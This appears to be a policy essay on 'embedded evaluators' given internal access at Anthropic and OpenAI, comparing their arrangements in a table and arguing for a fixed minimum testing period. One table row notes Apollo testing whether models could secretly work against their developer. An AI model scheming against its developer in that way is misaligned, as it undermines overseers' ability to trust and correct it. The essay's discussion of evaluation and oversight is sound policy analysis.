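In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside teams of "embedded evaluators" ongoing access similar to an employee's, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The evaluators would check whether a company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, made the same promise.

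Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Paying Accenture is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own criteria, which, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, include financial independence from the company.

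The arrangement with METR comes closer to the promise. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

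OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The table draws on Reuters for Anthropic's arrangements and on *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, for OpenAI's.

| Company | Evaluator | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legal advice or model architecture; narrow redactions, but no veto |
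| Anthropic | SecureBio | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI | Apollo | Whether models could secretly work against the company | Six people for four months; OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on models used only internally |
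| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

Evaluators such as METR are doing useful work. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. But thezvi argues that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, because its projects are short and none checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments.

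Anthropic compares giving independent researchers employee-level access to the way regulators place examiners inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies that banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people can't audit a frontier AI company. Bank examiners also work for the regulator, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators and can decline to renew the arrangements. A law could take those decisions away from the companies, but it couldn't quickly increase the number of skilled evaluators, and companies would still worry about trade secrets.

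### The case for a plain number

All these designs require a difficult judgement about what is adequate, what counts as a new failure, or which model is safer. With a fixed number of days, an official only has to compare two dates, so a small agency could check every developer, and a company that stopped on day 14 would have little to argue about.

Specifying a number also spares safety staff and outside evaluators a negotiation they may lose. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher whom thezvi quotes, describes watching outside auditors bargain with the company over small improvements in access during his last week there. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations, since Altman had already promised "employee-like" access. That wording left room for bargaining, which a fixed figure such as "twenty business days" would not have done.

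A minimum testing period can't make people use the time well. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in 2026, thinks the AI companies are not nearly careful enough and wants people to look beyond specific rules and laws to company culture, according to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. A fixed period protects testers who want to do more from managers who want to hurry, but it does little at a company where the testers don't want to do more either.

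Lawmakers can keep a fixed minimum, such as twenty days of testing, and still give developers reasons to exceed it. One reason is liability. Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits. Another is the risk that officials will block a model. His proposals, as reported in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, include independent testing and government authority to block unsafe models. If officials could still block a model that had met the minimum, its developer would have a reason to find the problems before they did.

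A twenty-day minimum would probably do the most good and the least harm if it applied to outside evaluators' access, since few of them now get anywhere near that long.
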